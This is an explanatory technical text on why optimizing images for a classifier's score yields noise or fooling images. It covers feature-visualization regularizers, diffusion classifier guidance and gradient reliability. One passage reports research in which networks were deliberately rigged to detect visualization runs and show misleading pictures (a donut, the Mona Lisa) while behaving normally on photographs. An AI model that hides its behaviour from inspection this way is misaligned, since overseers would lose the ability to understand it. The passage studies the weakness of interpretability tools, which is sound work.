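The backward pass through a convolution is a deconvolution, the same operation that some image generators use to enlarge a picture. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces much of the checkerboard texture in generated pictures to this operation.

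The 2009 results fit this explanation, since those networks had no strided convolutions or pooling and their visualizations were fairly clean, though the networks were also tiny. Uneven gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the evolutionary searches with direct encodings used no gradients and still ended in static or scattered dots. The networks must therefore respond strongly to such patterns regardless of how a search finds them. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

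### What each remedy changes

The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used is called an L2 penalty. In the update, it shrinks the whole picture slightly at each step:

$$x \leftarrow (1 - \gamma)\, x + \eta \, \nabla a(x)$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.01, so each step removed 1% of every pixel's difference from the average photograph. Only pixels that the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction stay far from the average. This prevents extreme values, but it treats a fine checkerboard the same as a broad patch of colour.

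A total-variation penalty targets fine patterns directly. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \right)$$

and the update becomes $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, (\nabla a(x) - \lambda \nabla R(x))$. The penalty pushes down a pixel that is brighter than its four neighbours and pushes up one that is darker. On a checkerboard every pixel is one or the other, so the penalty flattens the pattern as fast as it can flatten anything. A smooth ramp from dark to light stays as it is.

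Blurring the picture after every step has much the same effect. Olah and colleagues point out that it amounts to an L2 penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also weaken legitimate fine detail, especially edges. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges better. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the picture, so fine detail can still build up if it appears consistently in the gradient.

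Random transformations change the picture that the network sees. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a random amount $\tau$, and it computes the gradient through that change:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, a(\tau(x))$$

Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so a checkerboard that raises the activation in one position may lower it in the next. Over many random shifts, these effects tend to cancel. A shape 50 pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift, so its effects add up. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

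They combined these transformations with a change of coordinates. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Instead of pixels, the program adjusts a list of wave coefficients $z$, and it computes the picture as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $w$ contains a weight for each wave, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. The weight enters twice, once when the gradient passes back to $z$ and once when $z$ becomes a picture again. With plain gradient ascent, a wave of frequency $k$ therefore grows in proportion to $w_k^2$. If a fine wave has a hundredth of the weight of a broad one, an equal gradient moves it only a ten-thousandth as far.

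Unlike a penalty, this technique, called preconditioning, leaves the objective and its peaks unchanged. It can affect only which peak the search climbs and how quickly. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it just speeds up the search or leads it to a different peak. The pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests a speed-up, but preconditioning also reduced the fine patterns when used without any of the other remedies.

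### Fixing the spectrum

Giving high frequencies low weights slows the growth of fine patterns but doesn't prevent them. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues report that the Fourier method fails on modern networks however many transformations one adds. They averaged the frequency content of a vision transformer's visualizations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in real photographs. They did not see this on older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

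Their method, MACO, replaces the weights with a hard constraint. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and lets the search adjust only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r \, e^{i\varphi}), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \eta \, \nabla_\varphi \, a(x)$$

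Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. The magnitudes are fixed, so the optimizer cannot give the image more fine detail than an average photograph has. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because people recognize objects mainly by phase. They also kept random cropping and random added noise.

They gave the pictures to six other networks, which assigned the intended class to 48 to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64% of the Fourier pictures, depending on the network. They also asked 174 people to judge which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would activate a unit more. People who had first seen MACO pictures for the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from a group that saw no visualizations.

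Fel and colleagues then removed parts of each method and measured the effect on one vision transformer. Both distances in the table compare the visualizations with real photographs of the same class, and lower values mean a closer match. The transparency mask only hides unimportant areas of the finished picture.

| Method | Logit reached | Distance in the network's layers | Distance between distributions (FID) |
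|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| MACO without mask and crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| MACO without mask, crops and noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Within each method, the pictures closest to photographs have the lowest logits, so a search that only raises the logit would move away from them. But the trade-off depends on the constraint, since the full MACO method does better than the full Fourier method on the logit and on both distances.

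### The cost of a clearer picture

Every remedy adds information that does not come from the unit. A total-variation penalty favours smooth pictures, and fixed magnitudes give every picture the frequency content of a photograph. Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a spectrum. At one end, with no regularizer, the search produces adversarial examples. At the other end, the search becomes a lookup in the dataset, and the problem of dogs on grass returns. Learned image generators are close to that end. They give the most realistic pictures, but they also make it hardest to tell whether a detail came from the network or from the generator.

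The same doubt applies to simpler regularizers. A network may use fine textures that people barely notice. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, cite earlier evidence that networks can generalize well from high-frequency features that people cannot recognize. If a unit responds to such a texture, the noisy picture partly shows what the unit detects, and a smoothed picture hides it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to expose a misleading feature that a network has picked up. Changing the network can avoid some of the problem, since adversarially trained classifiers give clearer pictures with fewer regularizers.

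A clear picture can also mislead by being incomplete. Optimizing an image for one GoogLeNet unit produced what looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Dataset photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

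### Whether the pictures explain the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualization says anything about how it handles photographs. They first built networks in which it does not. To the last layer of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, they added a small circuit with a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from a visualization run. The detector has an easy task, because such a run starts from noise and never looks like a photograph at any step. With $F$ for a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ for one that responds to donuts and $k$ for a large constant, the circuit's output works like

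$$A = \max(0, \, F - k(1 - E)) + \max(0, \, D - kE)$$

For a photograph, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the unit responds to feathers. During visualization, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of the whole layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

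The researchers also manipulated visualizations without a detector. They added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce, which visualizations usually far exceed. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These networks were sabotaged on purpose, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They scored how similar the activations were on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between two photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a cat visualization were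 no closer to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This test covered only one network and the 2017 method, not MACO. Some difference in the early layers is also harmless, because a drawing of a cat doesn't need the fine texture of a photograph. But the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where it is harder to dismiss as harmless.

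The last argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. Suppose two units both have their maximum of 1 on picture $A$ and their minimum of 0 on picture $B$. Perfect visualizations of the two units are identical, yet on nearly every other picture one unit may output almost 1 and the other almost 0. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's output from the two extreme pictures and their values is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. The proof also covers networks trained in the usual way to fit a dataset. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. This worst-case result shows that a misleading network always exists, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

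Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and always alongside real examples. Later work has largely used it that way. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) cite the criticism, along with an earlier finding that synthetic pictures explain little more than photographs that activate a unit strongly. They still use visualizations to check whether a detector for a concept such as "horse" has learned something else. The check is useful because a detector can be accurate without having learned its concept. Detectors they trained without any examples of the concept still reached 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for normal ones.

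### Newer networks and sparse features

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still get noise when they leave out the constraints. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports high-frequency artifacts and pictures with no consistent overall structure. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also reports extreme pixel values. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the same failure and use the Fourier method with random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four then produced red and black spots for "ladybug", although the transformer's pictures were more diffuse.

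The usual regularizers do not always work for other kinds of images. Carloni (2025) found in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* that simple activation maximization gave little insight into networks for medical scans, and that a network's accuracy could rise while its visualizations became harder to interpret.

The trouble may come from visualizing single neurons, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Searching for images that maximize these features still requires constraints. *SALVE* (2025) uses L2 and total-variation penalties and random transformations to keep the images from becoming "adversarial or noisy".

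Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared raw channels with sparse features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the picture. They ran their search on that version. When the search started from scratch, it collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel and feature in their tuning runs. They therefore started from a picture that the model had generated while they amplified the target feature. They also penalized compressed values outside the range from −3 to 3, because such values were rare in the decoder's training and it turned them into garish colours.

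Even with these measures, most raw channels produced no clear picture. The picture for one channel mixed eyes, paws and feathers, and raised its activation to 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call such results adversarial maxima. But a picture with an unusually high activation can still be meaningful. A sparse feature that normally peaks at 3 to 4 reached 10.6 with a picture of diagonal strokes, and the photographs and paintings that activated it shared a diagonal composition.

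Other sparse features produced images of human figures, roses and cables. The evidence is qualitative, and the two researchers chose the settings whose images looked better to them. For one feature, stronger regularization turned a muddy texture into a clean cable. The dataset examples also showed cables, so the regularizer probably helped the search find something real, but the researchers could not have known that from the picture alone. The result can also resemble the starting picture. At one of the three denoising steps they examined for the human-figure feature, the search returned a plain image much like its starting point.

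## Diffusion sampling steered by an unsuitable classifier

Feature visualization uses simple regularizers, such as a preference for smooth pictures. A diffusion model is a much stronger prior because it learns from a large collection of pictures which ones are likely. In classifier guidance, the diffusion model produces the picture and a classifier's input gradient steers it towards a chosen class. The diffusion model should keep the picture natural while the classifier supplies the subject, and this often works. But with an unsuitable classifier, the class score may never rise, and even with a better one, the score can rise without the picture showing the class, so guidance can still produce fooling images.

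### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix each picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0, so $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise in $x_t$.

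To generate a picture, the program reverses this process, starting with static. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to compute a mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, then draws a slightly cleaner picture at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. After a few hundred steps, no visible noise remains.

The predicted noise also shows in which direction pictures become more likely:

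$$\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of $x_t$ among noisy pictures. Subtracting some of the predicted noise therefore moves the picture towards more probable ones. (Papers on diffusion call this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a classifier's score.)

### Adding a classifier's gradient

A model trained this way produces pictures of anything in its training data. To get a corgi, one needs the distribution of pictures given the label $y$ = "corgi". Bayes' rule states that

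$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $p(y)$ drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the picture:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, and the second is the gradient, with respect to the input, of a classifier's log confidence in "corgi". The same diffusion model can therefore be used with any set of labels for which someone has a classifier.

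Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built this into the sampling step. Close to $\mu$, they approximate the log confidence by a straight line with slope $g = \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line gives a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\Sigma g$. With an extra factor $s$, the guidance scale, the guided step is

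$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\, \Sigma\, g, \; \Sigma)$$

Suppose one pixel value has a variance of 0.01, and so a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gradient is 3. At $s = 1$ the classifier shifts the mean by 0.03, less than a third of the standard deviation, so the random draw matters more than the classifier. At $s = 10$ the shift is 0.3, three times the standard deviation.

Setting $s = 1$ follows Bayes' rule. A larger scale amounts to replacing the confidence $p(y \mid x)$ with its power $p(y \mid x)^s$, which favours pictures that the classifier labels $y$ with high confidence. Raising the confidence from 80% to 90% makes a picture 1.125 times as likely at $s = 1$, but about 3.2 times as likely at $s = 10$.

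Dhariwal and Nichol found that they needed the larger scale when guiding a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels. At $s = 1$, the classifier assigned about 50% confidence to the intended class, but the finished pictures did not look like that class. At $s = 10$, the confidence rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did show the class. The FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at $s = 1$ and 12.0 at $s = 10$.

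So pushing the score harder made the pictures more meaningful, the opposite of what happens in feature visualization without constraints. Dhariwal and Nichol write that they could increase the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. But the pictures became less varied. Recall, a measure of how much of the range of real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at $s = 10$.

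### Noisy pictures and naive guidance

The guided step takes the classifier's gradient at $x_t$, which is a noisy picture until the end of sampling. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained a classifier on pictures with the diffusion process's noise added. It also receives the step number, so it can adjust to the amount of noise. Some later papers call such a noise-trained classifier "robust", which other papers use only for adversarially trained classifiers.

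Every new set of labels and every new noise schedule requires training another special classifier. Naive guidance avoids this by using an existing classifier that was never trained on noisy inputs.

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier to recognize female faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on increasingly noisy pictures. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise steps. Sampling runs through these steps in reverse, so the classifier would be guessing for more than the first three quarters of the process.

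### Gradients that carry no information

In an earlier experiment in *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) compared naive guidance with guidance by a noise-trained classifier. They used their own dataset, SportBalls, in which each picture shows one of four kinds of ball on a white background. The two classifiers had the same architecture and differed only in their training pictures. Both were right more than 99% of the time on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, the noise-trained classifier was right 64.1% of the time and the ordinary one 26.65%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

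Each of the two classifiers then steered the same diffusion model to produce 64 pictures. With the noise-trained classifier, 62 of the 64 pictures (96.88%) ended up in the target class, and the FID was 26.6. With naive guidance, 10 of the 64 (15.63%) did, and the FID was 126.5.

The evaluation used the guiding classifier itself to decide whether a picture belonged to the target class. This weakens the good result, because a fooled classifier would also give a high score. It makes the bad result informative, because naive guidance did not achieve a high score even from the classifier whose gradient it followed. The pictures it produced are therefore not fooling images.

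To find out why, the researchers measured the cosine of the angle between the guidance directions at consecutive steps. This cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. It was high throughout sampling for the noise-trained classifier and close to 0 during most of sampling for the ordinary one. Weak gradients cannot explain the failure, because the experiment rescaled every gradient to a fixed strength relative to the diffusion model's mean.

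Naive guidance has trouble raising the classifier's score, while feature visualization does not, even though both start from noise and use a classifier that has only seen clean pictures. In naive guidance, a small enough step along the gradient does raise the score for the current noisy picture, but the sampling process probably undoes the gain. In feature visualization, the next step starts from the altered picture, so small gains add up. In diffusion sampling, the model removes part of what it predicts to be noise, and the random draw adds new noise. This largely erases the pattern that raised the score, and the next gradient points in an unrelated direction, so the classifier's successive changes don't move the picture towards anything.

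### A dog that scores as a cat

The score can also rise as intended without the picture changing to match. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) provides a clear example, although it does not use diffusion. It generated pictures from captions by searching over the input of BigGAN for a picture with a high CLIP score. BigGAN served the same purpose as the diffusion model, since everything it produces looks more or less like a photograph.

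In one test, the search started from a picture of a dog, with the caption "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose and the colours changed slightly, but the picture still showed a dog.

The researchers wanted a cat, but they describe the search as behaving like an adversarial attack that got stuck near its starting point. For comparison, they also attacked CLIP deliberately, changing every pixel of a natural picture by a small amount in the direction that raised the score. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher. Both procedures found an easy way to raise the score close to the starting picture, though only the second was meant to fool CLIP.

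Their remedy, AugCLIP, replaces the score of a picture with its average over random changes to the picture:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ s(x', c) \right]$$

Here $s(x', c)$ is the CLIP score of picture $x'$ for caption $c$, and $\pi$ shifts, resizes or recolours the picture $x$ or blanks out part of it. A pattern that raises the score only in one exact position gains little, as with the random shifts in feature visualization. With AugCLIP, the search soon turned the dog into a white cat.

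The cat's ordinary CLIP score had risen by about as much as the dog's had in the first search. The plain score, the only one the first search used, therefore could not distinguish success from failure. BigGAN did not help either, because it kept the picture looking like a photograph whether it showed a dog or a cat.

### Guidance and the classifier behind the metrics

Many evaluations of guided pictures also rely on a classifier. FID compares the features that Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, computes for generated and real pictures. The Inception score uses the same kind of network and is higher when the network classifies each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out that classifier guidance resembles a gradient-based attack on an image classifier. They asked whether guidance improves these metrics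 simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers.

The guiding classifier and the Inception network are different, so a pattern that exploits one would have to work on the other too. This is possible, since some images evolved on one ImageNet network kept their label on another.

Ho and Salimans answered with a method that does without a classifier. They train a single diffusion model to predict noise both with and without a label, by deleting the label at random for a share of the training pictures (10 or 20% worked better than 50%). During sampling, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

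$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction for the label $y$. A larger $w$ moves the picture further towards whatever distinguishes pictures of $y$ from pictures in general.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If both predictions were perfect, their difference would be proportional to the input gradient of an "implicit classifier" with $p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y) / p(x)$. But real predictions come from an unconstrained network, so their difference is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans therefore conclude that their sampler cannot count as a gradient-based attack on a classifier.

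On 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images, $w = 0.3$ gave an FID of 2.43, compared with 7.27 without guidance and 2.97 for the classifier guidance of Dhariwal and Nichol. The Inception score rose from 82 to 158. At $w = 4$ it reached 421, but the FID worsened to 21.5. Classifier guidance has the same trade-off between the two metrics.

These results show that good values on the metrics do not require classifier gradients. A method can still fool a network without its gradients, as image evolution did, but evolution used the network's confidences. The Inception network can influence classifier-free guidance only through the researchers' choice of $w$.

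It remains open whether part of the gain from *classifier* guidance was adversarial, because a second method can reach the same scores without adversarial effects even if the first relied on them. The results also do not show that the metrics match human judgment. Ho and Salimans note that strongly guided pictures, which have the highest Inception scores, have saturated colours.

### A CLIP score that people did not share

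Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, did ask people. They had trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters to generate pictures from captions, and they compared an early version of classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance. In CLIP guidance, the match between picture and caption takes the place of the log confidence:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + s\, \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t} \left( g(x_t) \cdot f(c) \right), \; \Sigma \right)$$

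where $g(x_t)$ is CLIP's vector for the noisy picture and $f(c)$ its vector for the caption. This was not naive guidance. The researchers had trained their own CLIP model on noisy pictures, because they expected the public one to give poor gradients. People who guided diffusion with the public model usually needed random alterations of the picture and extra penalties to get anything recognizable. The noise-trained CLIP produced pictures that the researchers judged equally good or better without these additions.

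The researchers used a public CLIP model to score how well the finished pictures matched their captions. CLIP guidance could raise this score much further than classifier-free guidance could. But on the metrics that do not involve CLIP, classifier-free guidance was as good or better nearly everywhere. They suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than matching the captions better.

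They tested this by showing people pairs of pictures and asking which fitted the caption better or looked more like a photograph. Each method ran at the scale that people liked best in a preliminary round. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Guidance | Looks like a photograph | Fits the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
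| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Classifier-free guidance led CLIP guidance by 82 Elo points for captions, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. Its lead for realism corresponds to about 71%. People thus ranked the two methods in the opposite order from the CLIP score.

That fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the experiment shows that the CLIP score was too high for the CLIP-guided pictures but doesn't identify the patterns responsible. Part of the rise in the score was real, since people preferred the guided pictures to unguided ones for fitting the caption about 69% of the time, but the public CLIP model's score exaggerated the improvement. The guiding model was noise-trained, so noise training does not prevent this kind of failure, although it does fix the useless gradients of naive guidance.

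### Why accuracy does not guarantee good gradients

A classifier earns its accuracy through its outputs, but guidance uses the slopes of those outputs. A function can be almost right everywhere and still have badly wrong slopes. Suppose that a classifier's log confidence differs from the correct value by

$$a \sin(x / a^2)$$

for a picture with a single pixel value $x$. This error is never larger than $a$. Its slope is $\frac{1}{a}\cos(x/a^2)$, which reaches $1/a$. With $a = 0.1$, the output is off by at most 0.1 and the slope by up to 10. With $a = 0.01$, the output is off by at most 0.01 and the slope by up to 100. As the classifier becomes more accurate, its gradient becomes less useful.

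*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) gives a different reason to distrust gradients. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla h(x)$, which can be anything. Two networks with identical confidences on every image can therefore have very different logit gradients. This result applies directly to feature visualization that maximizes a logit by gradient ascent.

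Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite this result as a reason to distrust ordinary guidance classifiers, and by guiding with an adversarially trained one they lowered the FID from 2.97 to 2.85. But the argument needs an extra step. Guidance follows the log confidence,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = S_y(x) - \log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

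where $S_k$ is the logit of class $k$. If every logit grows by $h(x)$, both terms grow by $h(x)$ and the difference stays the same. Adding a common function therefore cannot harm guidance. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the loss, which is minus this log confidence, separately, and show that its gradient can also change a great deal while its value does not. It is this second observation that matters for guidance, and it is of the same kind as the sine example.

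Given how freely gradients can vary, it is surprising that those of ordinary networks have any recognizable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, even though nobody trained them to. In their experiments, training that improved this implicit model made the gradients clearer, and training that worsened it made them less clear. The training that improved it also lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%.

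### How smoothness helps

In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) worked out when a well-trained classifier gives good guidance. They use the KL divergence to measure how far the classifier's predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, with zero meaning they are equal. Ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss reduces this divergence.

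They first prove that a small divergence is not enough. Their counterexample multiplies the true probability of the target class by

$$1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is the first pixel value. If $\delta$ shrinks as $1/n$, the divergence goes to zero while the error of the gradient does not. If it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still goes to zero and the squared error of the gradient grows in proportion to $n$. With $a = 1/\sqrt{n}$, this second case is almost exactly the sine error above.

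They also computed the counterexample for inputs with 50 dimensions. With $\delta = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the divergence from roughly 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the squared error rose from about 4 to about 300 even as the divergence fell.

A smoothness condition rules this out. The log confidence must have continuous second derivatives, and both the length of its gradient and the sum of its second derivatives along each pixel direction must stay below limits that become stricter as the noise increases. The sine error violates these limits because its second derivative reaches $1/a^3$. The true label probabilities satisfy them, since adding noise to the data blurs any sharp boundary between classes.

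For a smooth classifier with an average divergence of $\varepsilon^2$, Sahu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E} \left\| \nabla \log p(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \hat{p}(y \mid x) \right\|^2 \le \tilde{O}(d\,\varepsilon)$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The left side is the sum of the squared errors over all $d$ values, so the bound is about $\varepsilon$ per value. The full version also divides by the variance of the noise and the frequency of the class, so it is weaker for rare classes and towards the end of sampling, when little noise remains.

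The gradient improves more slowly than the outputs do. A hundredfold reduction in the divergence guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the gradient's squared error. No proof can improve this rate, because Sahu and colleagues construct smooth classifiers whose gradient error shrinks no faster.

The theorem is more useful for knowing what to look for in a classifier than for certifying a given one. Besides the fixed limits, it assumes that large gradients are rare in a precise sense, and Sahu and colleagues concede that this may not hold for typical deep networks. So they also ran an experiment on MNIST with two noise-trained networks, one with smooth activation functions and the other with activation functions whose slope jumps at some points. The two were almost equally good classifiers, with accuracies of 86.7% and 86.1% and losses of 0.4013 and 0.4018, but the smooth one had much smaller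 gradients and second derivatives. When each was used to steer a diffusion model, a third classifier recognized a larger share of the digits generated with the smooth one. The third classifier had not taken part in the guidance, so it provided a better test than the guiding classifier would have.

### Repairing naive guidance

Two changes to the sampling can make an ordinary classifier usable without retraining it. One is to show it a cleaner picture. At any step, the diffusion model's noise prediction gives an estimate of the finished picture:

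$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The classifier scores $\hat{x}_0$ instead of $x_t$, and the program computes the gradient through the classifier and the diffusion model, which takes considerably more memory and time. The other change is to combine the gradients of successive steps, so that a direction affects the sample only if it persists across steps. The 2024 study did this with Adam, an algorithm usually used to adjust a network's weights during training. The table gives the study's results on SportBalls.

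| Change | Naive: in target class | Naive: FID | Noise-trained: in target class | Noise-trained: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63% | 126.5 | 96.88% | 26.6 |
| Estimated clean picture | 39.06% | 103.3 | 81.25% | 38.1 |
| Adam | 15.63% | 127.5 | 92.19% | 26.6 |
| Both | 85.94% | 24.3 | 78.13% | 34.5 |

Adam alone did not improve naive guidance, because averaging directions that have no bearing on the class only produces a steadier push in a useless direction. The averaging helped a great deal once the classifier was given a picture it could interpret. Both changes together made the results worse for the noise-trained classifier, which needed no repair. With 64 pictures per setting, the difference between FIDs of 24.3 and 26.6 means little, but the improvement from 126.5 is too large to be due to chance.

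In a 2025 study, Vaeth and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 50,000 pictures per setting on CelebA and on a version of SportBalls with three kinds of ball. They did not rescale the gradients to a fixed strength. Without repairs, the ordinary classifier pushed the sampling so far off course that the diffusion model could not recover and produced no usable pictures.

The study also measured how much the classifier's gradient changes between two neighbouring noise levels, relative to the change in the picture. This ratio is a rough measure of the second derivatives that Sahu and colleagues later limited in their theorem. Giving the classifier the estimated clean picture restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients still varied more than those of a noise-trained classifier.

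A simple running average closed much of the remaining gap:

$$\nu_t = 0.99\, \nu_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\nu_t$ is the one that the sampler uses. Each gradient contributes only 1% when it first appears, so a direction has to recur over many steps before it has much effect. The average also starts at zero, which keeps guidance weak during the first steps, when the picture is nearly pure noise and the gradient is least reliable. Adam rescales the gradients by their recent size, which amplified the differences between steps, and picture quality deteriorated faster as the scale rose.

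On CelebA, combining estimated clean pictures with the running average produced pictures closer to real photographs of the target class than the noise-trained classifier did at any guidance scale. On SportBalls, where the target was a baseball, the classifier labelled 29.6% of pictures "baseball" without guidance and 91.1% with it. The FID relative to real pictures of baseballs fell from 155.2 to 18.5. The best scale varied from 15 on SportBalls to 150 on CelebA, so the method needs tuning for each case. The researchers used only one classifier architecture.

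The researchers again used the guiding classifier to count successes, so the FID for the target class is more trustworthy than the success rate. The two measures differ somewhat on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs, for which the researchers used a diffusion model that others had trained. The classifier labelled more than 99% of the guided faces female, but the FID relative to real female faces improved by only 7.5 points. When the unguided model would have produced a man, the guided picture often showed much the same face, with slight changes towards features the classifier treats as female.

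## Why a search for a high score ends in meaningless images

Evolution, gradient ascent and guided sampling work differently, but each can raise a class's score without making the picture look more like that class. Explanations for this come mostly from research on adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that researchers still have no consensus on the explanation. Some explanations concern the shape of the function a classifier computes, and others the patterns it learns from photographs.

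### Regions larger than the data

Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that a discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a picture. Training moves the model's class boundaries until its training photographs fall on the right sides, but those boundaries divide up the whole space of possible pictures. The region for "lion" can therefore be far larger than the part of it that contains lions. A picture in that region but far from any boundary may get high confidence however little it resembles a lion.

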